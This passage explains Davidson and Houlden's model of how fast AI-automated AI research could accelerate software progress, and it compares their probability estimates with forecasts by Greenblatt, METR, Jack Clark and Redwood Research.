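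In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency. If r starts at 1.2 and there is room for a 10¹¹-fold improvement, the middle of their range, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, when training is about 70 times as efficient. Progress then begins to slow, although it would remain much faster than today for some time. They say r could equally well fall much sooner or stay high almost until the limit. Their model doesn't include the possibility that a new kind of AI could move the limit.

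### Forecasts

To turn these estimates into a forecast, Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces every researcher with 30 equally good AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They hold its compute fixed and run the model many times with different values for the initial jump in speed, the room for improvement and r.

Davidson and Houlden collected several guesses for that jump. Five AI researchers thought overall AI progress would be about five times as fast, which would make software progress ten times as fast if software accounts for half of the total. The growth equation gives a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32 with a middle value of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

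They estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. They define a year of progress as a tenfold gain in effective compute, which is their estimate of the recent annual gain from chips and software together. Three years of progress would be a thousandfold gain, and software would have to supply all of it. They estimate a 40 percent chance that those three years would fit into four months.

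The first of these forecasts requires hardly any acceleration after the initial jump. If software research jumped to eight times its present speed and stayed there, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. The 60 percent therefore depends largely on the size of the jump, which depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that fixed compute sets no ceiling on the speed of research. With a ceiling of 5.7 times today's speed, as in one of the cases in the previous section, a year could bring at most 2.9 years of overall progress. More than ten years of overall progress in one year would require research to average over 20 times its present speed, which usually takes a large initial jump, a high r and a lot of room for improvement.

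Two other estimates use different definitions.

| Forecaster | Gain from software alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | More than 1,000-fold in one year | About 60 percent |
| Greenblatt | More than 500-fold above the existing trend | About 50 percent |
| Davidson | At least 100,000-fold in under a year | 10 to 40 percent |
| Davidson and Houlden | More than 10 billion-fold in one year | About 20 percent |

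The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Davidson contributed to three of the four rows, Greenblatt commented on the paper by Davidson and Houlden, and all of the estimates rely on similar evidence about r. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the shared assumptions are right. Anson Ho became more doubtful after looking at the dependence on scale in early 2026.

Other forecasts from 2025 and 2026 concern when an acceleration might start. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance of an AI that can build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is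 more cautious, but it raises the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by then from about 15 percent to just under 30.

That revision makes an early explosion more likely but doesn't change how large one would be. Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent applies only once AI can do all AI research. Multiplying it by Redwood Research's figure gives roughly a 17 percent chance that such AI exists by the end of 2028 and then produces more than three years of progress in one year from software alone. The two probabilities may be linked, however. Eth and Davidson argue that if full automation arrives sooner, people will have used up fewer easy improvements, so r is more likely to still be above 1.
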